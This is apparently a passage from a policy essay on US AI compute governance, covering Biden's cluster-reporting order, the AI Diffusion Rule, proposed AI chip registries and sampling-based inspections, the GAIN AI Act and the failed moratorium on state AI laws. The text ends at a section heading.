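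Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The requirement covered clusters housed in a single data center, with network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. The reports came close to a registry of the country's largest clusters, but they did not track individual chips or their sale.

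The order did not give a number format for the cluster threshold, and the format makes a large difference. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion dense operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, which were the more common choice for training at the time. The threshold therefore works out at:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100s at 8 bits

10^20 ÷ (0.9895 × 10^15) ≈ 101,000 H100s at 16 bits

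Elon Musk announced in September 2024 that his company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s running in Memphis. Its capacity was about 1 percent below the threshold when measured at 16 bits, but almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. The words "theoretical maximum" support using the 8-bit figure. A cluster exactly at the threshold would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10^26 operations, or about 29 days at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed.

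ECRA governs exports, so it could not serve as the legal basis for these reports. The order relied instead on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defense. According to Dorsey & Whitney (2024), the justification was that the government needed to know whether American industry could supply the products and services that defense requires. Critics thought this stretched a law about production to cover oversight. In March 2024 a Republican-led House subcommittee held a hearing titled "White House Overreach on AI", but Congress passed nothing to stop the reports.

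The White House announced in January 2024 that Commerce had begun to use the act to collect information from developers. In September BIS proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have had to notify BIS of qualifying activities planned for the next six months and then answer its follow-up questions. The proposal kept both compute thresholds but raised the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. BIS had not finalized the rule when Biden left office, and President Trump revoked the underlying order on his first day back.

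To regulate cloud computing, the order relied on IEEPA and an existing national emergency over foreign cyberattacks. It directed Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer that trained a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Providers would also have to ensure that their foreign resellers checked each foreign customer's identity and kept records such as payment details and internet addresses. Commerce proposed rules for customer checks in January 2024, but these too were not final a year later.

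Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* presented the BIS proposal as a response to the absence of federal legislation. Biden's order fits the deadlock hypothesis better than the chip rules do, since Republicans held the House and no broad AI law was close to passing. But he signed it less than seven weeks after the Senate began its main series of meetings on AI, when Congress had had little time to try to pass a law.

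### The AI Diffusion Rule

On January 13, 2025, a week before the end of Biden's term, BIS announced its most ambitious chip rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. As ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* describes, the rule required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. It also restricted exports of the unpublished weights of some advanced AI models.

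Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* sets out three groups of countries:

| Group | Members | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | 18, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom | Exempt from the caps |
| Most other countries | About 120 | Capped |
| Adversaries | Including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | Barred |

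The cap for a country in the middle group was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 through 2027, according to LexBlog. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,832, so:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

A government that made security commitments to the United States could get up to double the cap, or about 100,000 chips. Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* notes that BIS would refuse applications above the cap. Small orders did not count toward it. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) describes an exception under which a single recipient could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Companies that met strict security requirements could apply for separate authorizations.

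The ordinary cap would have limited a country, over three years, to almost exactly the computing power of one cluster at the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order, measured at 8 bits. xAI already had twice that much in one building.

Supporters of the rule argued that it affected few countries in practice, because most AI data centers were already in the United States and the exempt countries. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Washington research center CSIS, responds that this ignores where the industry was growing. Malaysia was on track to become the world's third-largest data center country by 2026, and India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had also made plans that depended on more compute. The objection seems right about the burden on such countries, but it does not show whether the caps would have kept chips away from China.

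BIS again issued an interim final rule, so Congress did not vote on it and companies could comment only after it was issued. Most of the duties began on May 15, 2025, under the next administration, which decided not to enforce them. BIS announced on May 13 that it would rescind the rule.

### What Congress did in 2023 and 2024

In late 2023, Democratic senators Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, and Martin Heinrich joined Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young to hold nine closed meetings on AI, called AI Insight Forums. From September to December, they met with company executives, researchers, union leaders and civil rights advocates. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA attended the first meeting.

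In May 2024 the four senators published a roadmap. They recommended that the government raise its annual spending on AI research outside defense to at least $32 billion, and they asked committees to consider whether and when to put export controls on powerful AI systems. They left the drafting of any bills to those committees.

Members of Congress had meanwhile introduced several bills on compute, besides the first proposals to register chips. The CLOUD AI Act would have stopped Americans from renting controlled chips to Chinese users. The Remote Access Security Act was broader and would have let BIS require licenses for remote use of controlled technology. The ENFORCE Act would have given BIS clear authority over exports of AI models. The CREATE AI Act would have set up a permanent public supply of compute for researchers.

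| Bill | Introduced | Furthest stage by January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| CLOUD AI Act | July 2023 | Sent to a House committee, which did not vote on it |
| CREATE AI Act | July 2023 | A committee in each chamber approved it |
| ENFORCE Act | May 2024 | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it |
| Remote Access Security Act | April 2024 | The House passed it in September 2024 |

None of the four measures got a vote on the Senate floor, so a filibuster did not directly defeat any of them. Crowded committees, little floor time and an election year more likely held them up before that point. The House also lost three weeks in October 2023 because Republicans removed their speaker and could not agree on another. Congress passed its annual defense bill in both years, but negotiators left out all four measures.

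The ENFORCE Act is the strongest evidence for the deadlock hypothesis. The bill stalled after its committee vote in May 2024, and eight months later BIS controlled the weights of some AI models as part of the Diffusion Rule. However, BIS did this under ECRA as it stood, so if that law was already broad enough, the bill's failure may have made little difference to what BIS could do. The failure of the cloud bills may have mattered more, since ECRA's power over remote access was less certain and the Biden administration relied on IEEPA for its proposed customer checks.

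### Why the CHIPS Act passed

Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act a few months before this period of divided government began, and Biden signed it on August 9, 2022. The act provided about $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry, including $39 billion to help companies build and expand factories in the United States. It also created a 25 percent tax credit for investment in chip manufacturing.

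The bill was hard to pass, even with one party controlling Congress and the White House. Congress had created the subsidy program in the fiscal 2021 defense bill, enacted over President Trump's veto, but had not funded it. The Senate passed a much larger bill with the money in June 2021, the House passed a different one in February 2022, and the two chambers spent months trying to reconcile them. Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, then threatened to block the bill unless Democrats gave up an unrelated budget package. The final, narrower version passed the Senate 64 to 33, with 17 Republicans and 47 members of the Democratic caucus in favor.

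Subsidies are politically easier than export controls, which take sales away from a few companies that can afford lobbyists. The CHIPS Act gave money to a few companies, spread the cost across taxpayers and promised factories in particular states, including Ohio, Arizona and Texas. A chip shortage during the pandemic had also shut down car plants, so voters could see the problem. The act barred companies that took the money from expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years, but a company could avoid this restriction by turning down the subsidy.

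Supporters of the subsidies also needed Congress, because Biden could not spend $39 billion on factories until it appropriated the money. Restricting chip sales to China required only a BIS rule, which his administration issued two months after he signed the act.

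## 2023 and 2024: proposals to register AI chips

BIS learns from export licenses about chips that leave the country for certain destinations, and Biden's 2023 order required reports on the largest American clusters. Neither gave the government a list of who held each AI chip. In 2023 and 2024, several researchers proposed a registry that would record who held each chip from the factory until its destruction. Neither Congress nor BIS had created one by December 2026, and no bill in Congress appears to have proposed registering individual chips held inside the United States.

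### How a registry would work

Most of the proposals follow a chip through the same events:

| Event | Who reports | What the registry records |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | The chip's maker | A unique serial number |
| First sale | The seller | The buyer and the planned location |
| Resale or move | The current owner | The new owner or location |
| Loss or destruction | The current owner | The chip's removal from use |
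| Audit | An inspector | Whether the chip is where the registry lists it |

Sastry and colleagues suggest that chip producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer to a registry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assigns the reporting to chip owners and data center operators, and rates such a registry as highly feasible in less than a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that the registry also record what each owner plans to do with the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would probably run an American registry. Most of the international proposals would give that role to a group of governments or a new body modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

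Manufacturers often already burn serial numbers into chips, but a dishonest owner might try to put a chip's number on a different chip. Sastry and colleagues mention a possible safeguard, a physically unclonable function, which uses a device's physical quirks as a fingerprint. They leave open how to add an identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. They worry less about factories secretly making unregistered "ghost chips", because advanced chips are hard to produce.

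Before a chip reaches its first owner, it passes through companies that cut it from a silicon wafer and package it. If it disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that this gives every company in the chain a reason to watch for diversion. The penalty would have to be large to matter to companies that buy chips by the thousand. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill that covered data centers rather than individual chips, would have set fines of up to $1 million a day.

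Owners could also lie about where a chip is. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) describes a check in which a server at a known location sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away.

### Inspecting a sample of chips

Inspecting every chip would be expensive, but Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how a random sample could be enough. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Shavit, a researcher at Harvard, wanted governments to be able to detect large training runs that break agreed rules, whether a domestic law or a treaty. The design has three parts:

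1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a digital fingerprint of the part of the model that the chip is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including its data and settings. Inspectors use a secure computer to repeat short stretches of the training and check that the record matches the fingerprints.
3. A directory lists the owner of every AI chip, so that inspectors can choose chips at random.

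Suppose a share *f* of a company's chips took part in a forbidden run, and inspectors pick *s* chips at random. Each pick has a probability of 1 − *f* of missing the run, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*s*. The probability of finding at least one chip that took part is therefore:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*s*

If a company owns 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them, *f* is 0.01. The probability that 100 inspections find at least one of the 1,000 used chips is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. With 230 inspections, it rises to 90 percent.

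| Share of chips in the run | Inspections for a 90% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

If a run uses a fixed share of a company's chips, the number of inspections needed hardly depends on how many chips the company has. But a run of a fixed size uses a smaller share of a larger stock, so a company with ten times as many chips needs about ten times as many inspections.

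Shavit's full formula also accounts for chips that took part but had not yet saved a fingerprint. If chips save one every ten days on average, about 95 percent of them will have saved at least one after 30 days. In the example, this cuts the chance of success per inspection from 1 percent to 0.95 percent and raises the number of inspections needed for a 90 percent chance from 230 to 242.

The same method could work worldwide. Shavit assumed a global stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. For a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end, inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in Biden's order, uses ten times as many chips, so about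 23,000 checks a year would be enough.

These figures assume that the registry lists every chip. If the company in the example trained its model on 1,000 chips missing from the registry, *f* would be zero among the registered chips, and inspecting any number of them would not reveal the run. Shavit therefore wants to track chips from the factory.

Parts of Shavit's design need a secure way to prove that a training record is genuine and a simple way for the chip to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, but he had neither. Enforcing export controls would require much less, because an inspector would only need to find the chip and read its serial number. If a company had secretly resold 1 percent of its chips, 230 checks would have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one missing.

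### Registration and wider compute policy

Sastry and colleagues divide compute policy into three functions: visibility (knowing who has compute), allocation (influencing who gets it) and enforcement (stopping people from breaking the rules). They list a chip registry under visibility. With a registry, policymakers would know how much computing power each company or country has and could use that information in other policies. Some of the allocation and enforcement ideas in the paper are far more intrusive, including yearly limits on chip production and hardware that lets a regulator restrict a chip remotely.

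A registry shows who owns a chip but not who rents it, so Sastry and colleagues propose combining it with checks by cloud companies on their customers.

A registry limited to data center chips would reveal little about private individuals, so protecting trade secrets is the harder problem. An employee who left the regulator could take those secrets to a rival company. As a precedent for reporting private transactions, Sastry and colleagues cite the existing requirement that American businesses report cash payments of more than $10,000 to the tax authorities.

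### The 2024 plan for an American registry

Cheng's *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, published in April 2024 by the AI policy research group Convergence Analysis, contains the most developed plan for the United States. It proposes a law directing the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to set up a registry of high-end AI chips. Manufacturers would register each chip, and owners would report transfers. The law would also give BIS more money and extend its authority to transfers between foreign companies.

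Registering chips at manufacture would be the easiest step, because the government would have to work with only two or three companies. NVIDIA and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, and most other designers kept their chips and sold access to them through the cloud.

Tracking the chips afterward would be harder. Cheng's main domestic precedent was the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, under which American organizations report transfers of defense-related goods. But there was no precedent for making one foreign company report a sale to another. Cheng proposed expanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which applies American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. If a company in Malaysia resold its chips to one in India without reporting the sale, the United States could cut the seller off from American supplies, including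 future AI chips. Cheng expected allies to object to this as overreach and surveillance.

Cheng considered adding security features to the chips themselves but concluded that they would be difficult to build and probably possible to bypass.

The plan called for a statute even though Cheng did not expect Congress to pass one soon. He argued that the executive branch could create the registry itself, most likely through an executive order to BIS. But BIS was badly underfunded, and a president usually cannot give an agency more money without Congress. BIS could not raise the money through license fees either, because the law bars it from charging them, as the Congressional Research Service notes.

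### How the forecasts turned out

| Cheng's forecast in April 2024 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The executive branch would probably be interested in creating a registry in the near future | Neither Biden nor Trump created one |
| Gridlock made a registration law unlikely in the near future | Congress did not pass one |
| The executive branch was unlikely to require security features in chips at that time | BIS did not, but members of Congress proposed location verification in 2025 |

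The first forecast, the most important one, was wrong. BIS instead turned to cluster reports, national caps on chip exports and lists of remote users. In June 2025 researchers were still urging BIS to require notification of AI chip exports, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). *Policy Actions For Reliable And Robust AI Compute Governance*, a memo written after the Diffusion Rule's withdrawal, recommends the same manufacturing and transfer reports that Cheng recommended.

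As forecast, Congress has not created a domestic registry of AI chips, but gridlock may not be the reason. No member seems to have introduced a bill to create one, and a filibuster or veto can only stop a bill that has been introduced. A lack of money alone doesn't explain the outcome either. By mid-January 2026, both chambers had passed a spending package that funded the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), and this did not lead to a registry.

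The registry is therefore a counterexample to the deadlock hypothesis. Congress did not act, and two presidents did not fill the gap, even though Cheng thought the president had the power to do so. Cheng may have overestimated that power for chips that stay in the country, since ECRA could not authorize even Biden's cluster reports.

Cheng also predicted that a worldwide registry would reduce smuggling immediately. Nobody has tested this, because no country has adopted his plan.

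### Chips a registry would miss

Shavit warned in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, and that governments might be unable to find some of them. Many also lacked the security features that his proposed inspections required. Old chips matter less as new ones get faster, but enough of them can still put a company over a threshold. For example, the government might watch for anyone with the equivalent of 50,500 H100s, which is the cluster threshold in Biden's order at 8-bit precision. A company with 45,000 registered H100s would appear to be below it. If the company also had 20,000 unregistered A100s, each with a little under a third of an H100's total processing performance (TPP), it would have the equivalent of about 51,300 H100s.

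Using old and new chips together used to be awkward. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes that newer training methods handle mixed hardware better, which makes unregistered chips more useful to someone trying to avoid the rules. But splitting training across many sites is less efficient and requires more chips in total, which would be hard to hide if a registry covered most of the world's chips. The paper therefore calls a registry a potent countermeasure.

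Another gap is consumer graphics cards, which Shavit exempts because monitoring people's personal computers would be unacceptable. They are poor substitutes for data center chips in large training runs because they exchange data with other chips slowly: 64 gigabytes per second for NVIDIA's RTX 4090 gaming card, compared with 900 for an H100. Researchers have shown that training over slow connections is possible, but it is much slower and much more expensive.

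Data center chips can also spread among many small owners. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if this continues. It suggests limiting direct sales to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead, which would make the chips easier to track but small companies more dependent on the large cloud providers. Alternatively, a registry could exempt small sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a separate register of data centers that use more than one megawatt, or roughly 1,000 H100s. A smuggler could stay below the limit by dividing chips among several buildings, so the limit would need to apply to each owner's total.

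These gaps weaken a registry but don't make it useless. They grow with every year of unregistered sales, which is a good argument for starting to register new data center chips early.

### Why Congress chose to track exports

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* came closer to domestic registration than any other bill. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the bill's sponsors as Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. They introduced it on December 19, 2024, and it died when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

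The bill would have required owners of data centers above the cluster threshold in Biden's order to report each facility's location and owner. Chip sellers would have had to identify foreign customers and ask where they would use the chips. The bill did not require serial numbers or a record of sales between Americans, so it would not have shown who held a particular chip.

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group outside Congress, had gone further. Its *Model Legislation* (2024), which it offered to congressional offices, included permits for AI development and "hardware monitoring". Later proposals in Congress focused on AI developers or on exports. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill, calls for licensed assessors to review the safety practices of very large developers. The three chip bills in the 2026 defense bill restrict sales of AI chips to foreign competitors, require measures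 to detect chip smuggling and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, as Rocco describes in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers diverted 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. It used this figure to argue for tracking exported chips under the Chip Security Act. The bill's House supporters included Republicans Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar and Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Ted Lieu. Members could back it as a way to enforce existing restrictions.

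A domestic registry would have had no comparable rule to enforce, because federal law does not limit how many AI chips an American company may own. Supporters could argue that it would help the government prepare for future risks, and Cheng wrote that it would lay the groundwork for policies such as limits on an organization's compute. But companies that feared such limits would have good reason to oppose the registry too. American companies would also do most of the paperwork. These differences probably explain why export tracking attracted sponsors and domestic registration did not, although Congress has not held votes that would show whether support for the two differs.

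Even a proposal to track exported chips drew criticism. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* objected that a draft of the Chip Security Act did not specify what would happen if users faked a chip's location signal, and warned that badly designed controls could damage foreign trust in American technology.

Tracking only exports would also miss some smuggled chips. A smuggler can buy chips from an American reseller and ship them abroad without applying for a license, so those chips would never appear in a record that starts with licensed exports. A domestic registry would at least show who bought them last.

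## 2025: chip bills and a ban on state AI laws fail in Congress

Congress passed no new controls on AI chips in 2025, even though Republicans controlled the White House and both chambers throughout the year and members of both parties wanted tighter limits on chip sales to China. The GAIN AI Act came closest. The Senate passed it in October as part of the annual defense bill, but NVIDIA and the White House lobbied against it, and negotiators left it out of the final text in December. The White House also wanted a ban on state AI laws, which Congress turned down twice.

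### Chip bills in the House

Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House version. Both bills stayed in committee for the rest of the year. The chipmaker AMD lobbied on the legislation in the third quarter, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and Quiver Quantitative quotes a fourth-quarter NVIDIA filing that mentions the act. Such filings show which bills a company discussed with officials, but not which side it took.

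Huizenga also tried to attach the bill to the House defense bill. His draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (House Rules Committee, 2025), left a deadline blank and still contained a drafter's question about what kind of record it required. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, offered the GAIN AI Act in a separate amendment a few days later.

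The House took up the defense bill under a "structured rule", which allows votes only on amendments that the Rules Committee selects, according to the committee's *House Report 119-255*. It passed the bill 231–196 on September 10 without either measure, according to Akin's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). The Rules Committee most likely did not select the two amendments, so most House members never had to take a position on them.

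### What the GAIN AI Act required

GAIN stands for Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence. Its Senate sponsors were Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. They submitted it as a defense bill amendment on September 2, printed in the Congressional Record as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). Before BIS could license a sale of AI chips to China or another country of concern, the seller would have to:

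1. Publish a notice of the planned sale, with the price and quantity.
2. Give American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for some or all of the chips on the same terms.
3. Sell to those buyers first.
4. Certify that it had no backlog of American orders for the chip or a comparable one, that it did not foresee the sale causing a backlog or taking production capacity from Americans, and that it was not offering foreigners a better deal.

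BIS would have to refuse any application without the certificate.

Suppose NVIDIA wanted to sell 10,000 chips to a Chinese company, and American buyers asked for 3,000 of them. The right of first refusal alone would let NVIDIA ship the other 7,000 after about three weeks. But if NVIDIA also had a backlog of American orders for a comparable chip, it couldn't ship any. The right of first refusal would mainly delay sales, while the backlog test could stop them completely for a company that was selling everything it made.

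The amendment also covered chips that NVIDIA had designed to comply with the 2023 export rules. The H20 was just under the amendment's limits on TPP and performance density, but it was covered because its memory bandwidth is well above the separate threshold of 1,400 gigabytes per second.

### Passage in the Senate

Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, included GAIN in his manager's amendment, a package of changes the Senate adopts together. Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025) reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Senate Republicans in September to remove it. They kept it. On October 9 the Senate adopted the package by unanimous consent and passed the defense bill 77–20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026).

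Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes the package as a set of noncontroversial amendments, even though a White House adviser was already trying to remove the GAIN provision. Senators did not vote on GAIN separately, so the 77 votes do not measure support for it. Its supporters were unusually varied. Banks promoted it on Steve Bannon's podcast as an "American first" measure, while Warren said it would keep small businesses and startups from waiting in line behind Chinese technology giants.

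### The November revision

On November 6 Banks and Warren introduced a revised version, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), as a separate bill. Cotton and Dave McCormick joined from the Republican side, and Chuck Schumer and Chris Coons from the Democratic side. The revision answered several complaints about the September text:

| | September amendment | November bill |
|---|---|---|
| Where sellers need a license | Everywhere except a list of favored countries | Countries of concern, and companies with headquarters there |
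| Public notice | Includes price and quantity | Sellers need not reveal prices, customers or contract terms |
| Backlog | Not defined | A documented American order that the seller cannot fill within normal delivery times |
| American companies' own data centers abroad | No special treatment | "Trusted" companies exempt from some existing license requirements |

To count as trusted, a company would have to secure its chips against theft and diversion, keep at least half of its computing power in the United States, and either undergo annual audits or attest that it was complying. Owners from countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company.

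Ryan Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, considered this exemption the most important part of the bill. His article *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* (2025) argued that the big cloud companies already met most of the conditions and that the exemption would let them build data centers much faster in places such as Abu Dhabi and Singapore. The Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft publicly supported the bill, that Amazon's cloud officials privately told Senate staff they did too, and that the AI developer Anthropic also backed it (summarized in Business Recorder, *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports*, 2025). Meta and Google took no position.

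### Were chips or electricity in short supply?

Supporters of GAIN assumed that a chip sold to China was a chip an American could not buy. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA* (2025) pointed out that in late 2024 customers had already booked about a year's supply of Blackwell, NVIDIA's newest line of AI chips. Chips for China used the same scarce memory and packaging lines. The letter also quoted NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling investors in August 2025, "Everything's sold out." The group argued that if chips were plentiful, NVIDIA could fill its American orders and still sell to China, so the bill would cost it little.

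NVIDIA replied that it never deprived American customers to serve others and that the bill would solve "a problem that does not exist", according to Malaya's *Nvidia says GAIN AI Act would restrict competition* (2025). CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI* cites Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who said in July that there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. The article calls the bill protectionism because it would ration chips too weak to need security controls.

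Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) argues that electricity was increasingly the real constraint. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said in October that in recent years the company had been short of space or power rather than chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said power might be the bottleneck, though he expected chips might become one later.

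These statements can all be true. NVIDIA can sell every chip it makes while its largest customers wait for electricity to run them, and a startup with a small order can still be among the last to get chips. But it's unclear how much the startup would gain if NVIDIA sold fewer chips to China. It would probably not want an H20, so it would benefit only if NVIDIA used the freed capacity for better chips and didn't sell them all to the same large customers. Microsoft's and Amazon's support is also weak evidence of a chip shortage, given what their own executives said about power, and the exemption for data centers abroad explains it at least as well.

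Brookings also argued that Chinese buyers would pay less for chips that an American buyer could take at the last minute. It said foreign chipmakers could use the public notices to compete for the same customers, and regulators could decide after an unexpected shortage that the seller should have foreseen it. The November text addressed much of the notice problem by protecting prices and customers' names, but sellers would still have had to predict backlogs for the next 12 months.

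The deeper disagreement was whether the United States should want to sell these chips to China at all. Sacks argued that restrictions would drive customers to Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips. Fedasiuk argued that every American chip sold in China left Huawei with one more to sell abroad. Which effect is larger depends on how many chips Huawei can make. If it can't meet demand in China, American sales there free some of its chips for export, but if it has spare capacity, keeping American chips out mostly gives it more business.

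### Removal from the defense bill

In mid-November, President Trump had still not taken a public position on GAIN. But by November 19, the White House Office of Legislative Affairs had joined Sacks's effort, and officials were calling members of Congress, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise, to ask them to oppose the bill, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

Huang came to Washington on December 3. He discussed chip exports with Trump, according to a Reuters source cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia lobbies White House and wins loosened AI GPU export control*, and met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. The same day, Bloomberg reported that GAIN was not in the defense bill, in an article that Transport Topics republished as *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not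 expected to make it* (2025) had reported the same, citing two sources, so Huang's visit probably came too late to decide the matter.

Leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees negotiated the text without a conference committee and released it on December 8. The House passed it 312–112 on December 10, the Senate passed it 77–20 on December 17, and Trump signed it on December 18. No public vote shows who wanted GAIN removed.

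The FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese AI and other sensitive technologies, was also in the Senate's defense bill but not the House's. Negotiators kept it anyway, and it became law as the COINS Act. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, describes it as possibly the defense law's most significant step to separate the two countries' technology industries. The defense law also bars the Defense Department from using AI models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

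White House opposition is the most obvious reason that GAIN was left out, but it also differed from the investment limits in other ways. The limits built on a 2023 executive order whose rules were still in force. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Banking Committee, supported them and celebrated their inclusion (Senate Banking Committee, *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins*, 2025). The limits also did not threaten the sales of Nvidia, the world's most valuable company.

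NVIDIA spent $4.95 million on federal lobbying in 2025, nearly eight times as much as in 2024, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. But Microsoft, which supported GAIN, spent $10.1 million. Both totals cover lobbying on many subjects, but they suggest that money mattered less than White House support.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. This moratorium was a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) counts more than 1,000 state bills that it would have affected. Supporters argued that companies needed one national standard instead of many state laws. Microsoft and Meta made the moratorium a top priority, and Sacks and Kratsios also backed it, according to Bloomberg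 Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).

Republicans chose the budget bill because it used reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget measures by simple majority, so they would not need any Democratic votes. But provisions in such a bill have to affect federal spending or revenue, which probably explains why the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to $500 million in grants for internet access. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* dates that version to June 5.

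According to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025), some Republican senators did not want to put popular internet grants at risk, and some thought their states already had good AI laws. Republican governors also objected, including Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Democrats such as Maria Cantwell of Washington mainly wanted to protect state consumer laws. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reports that parents whose children had died after online harms asked senators to remove the ban.

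Republican Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, but abandoned it within a day. She then joined Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins and Democrat Ed Markey in an amendment to remove the moratorium, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). The Senate approved the amendment 99–1 early on July 1.

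That vote overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz, who had proposed the Senate's version, voted to remove it after the deal collapsed, and other supporters presumably did the same. Still, a handful of Republican defections was enough to defeat the moratorium even when it needed only a simple majority.

### The second attempt

In late 2025, Cruz and Scalise circulated new language to preempt state AI laws through the defense bill, and Trump publicly asked Congress to pass it. Bloomberg Government's *Year-End Defense Bill Lures Lobbyists Looking to Hitch a Ride* (2025) quotes a technology lobbyist calling the bill "the last train leaving the station in 2025".

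Many of the same people objected. BABL AI's *Scalise Says GOP Searching for New Path to Advance AI Preemption* lists Sanders, Florida governor Ron DeSantis and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene among the Republican opponents. Democrats also complained that the White House and the industry were negotiating only with Republican leaders, according to Courier Newsroom. Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, thought AI policy belonged in a different bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) quotes Scalise telling reporters on December 2 that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. Republicans began looking for another place to put it.

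### Why preemption became the price of a wider AI law

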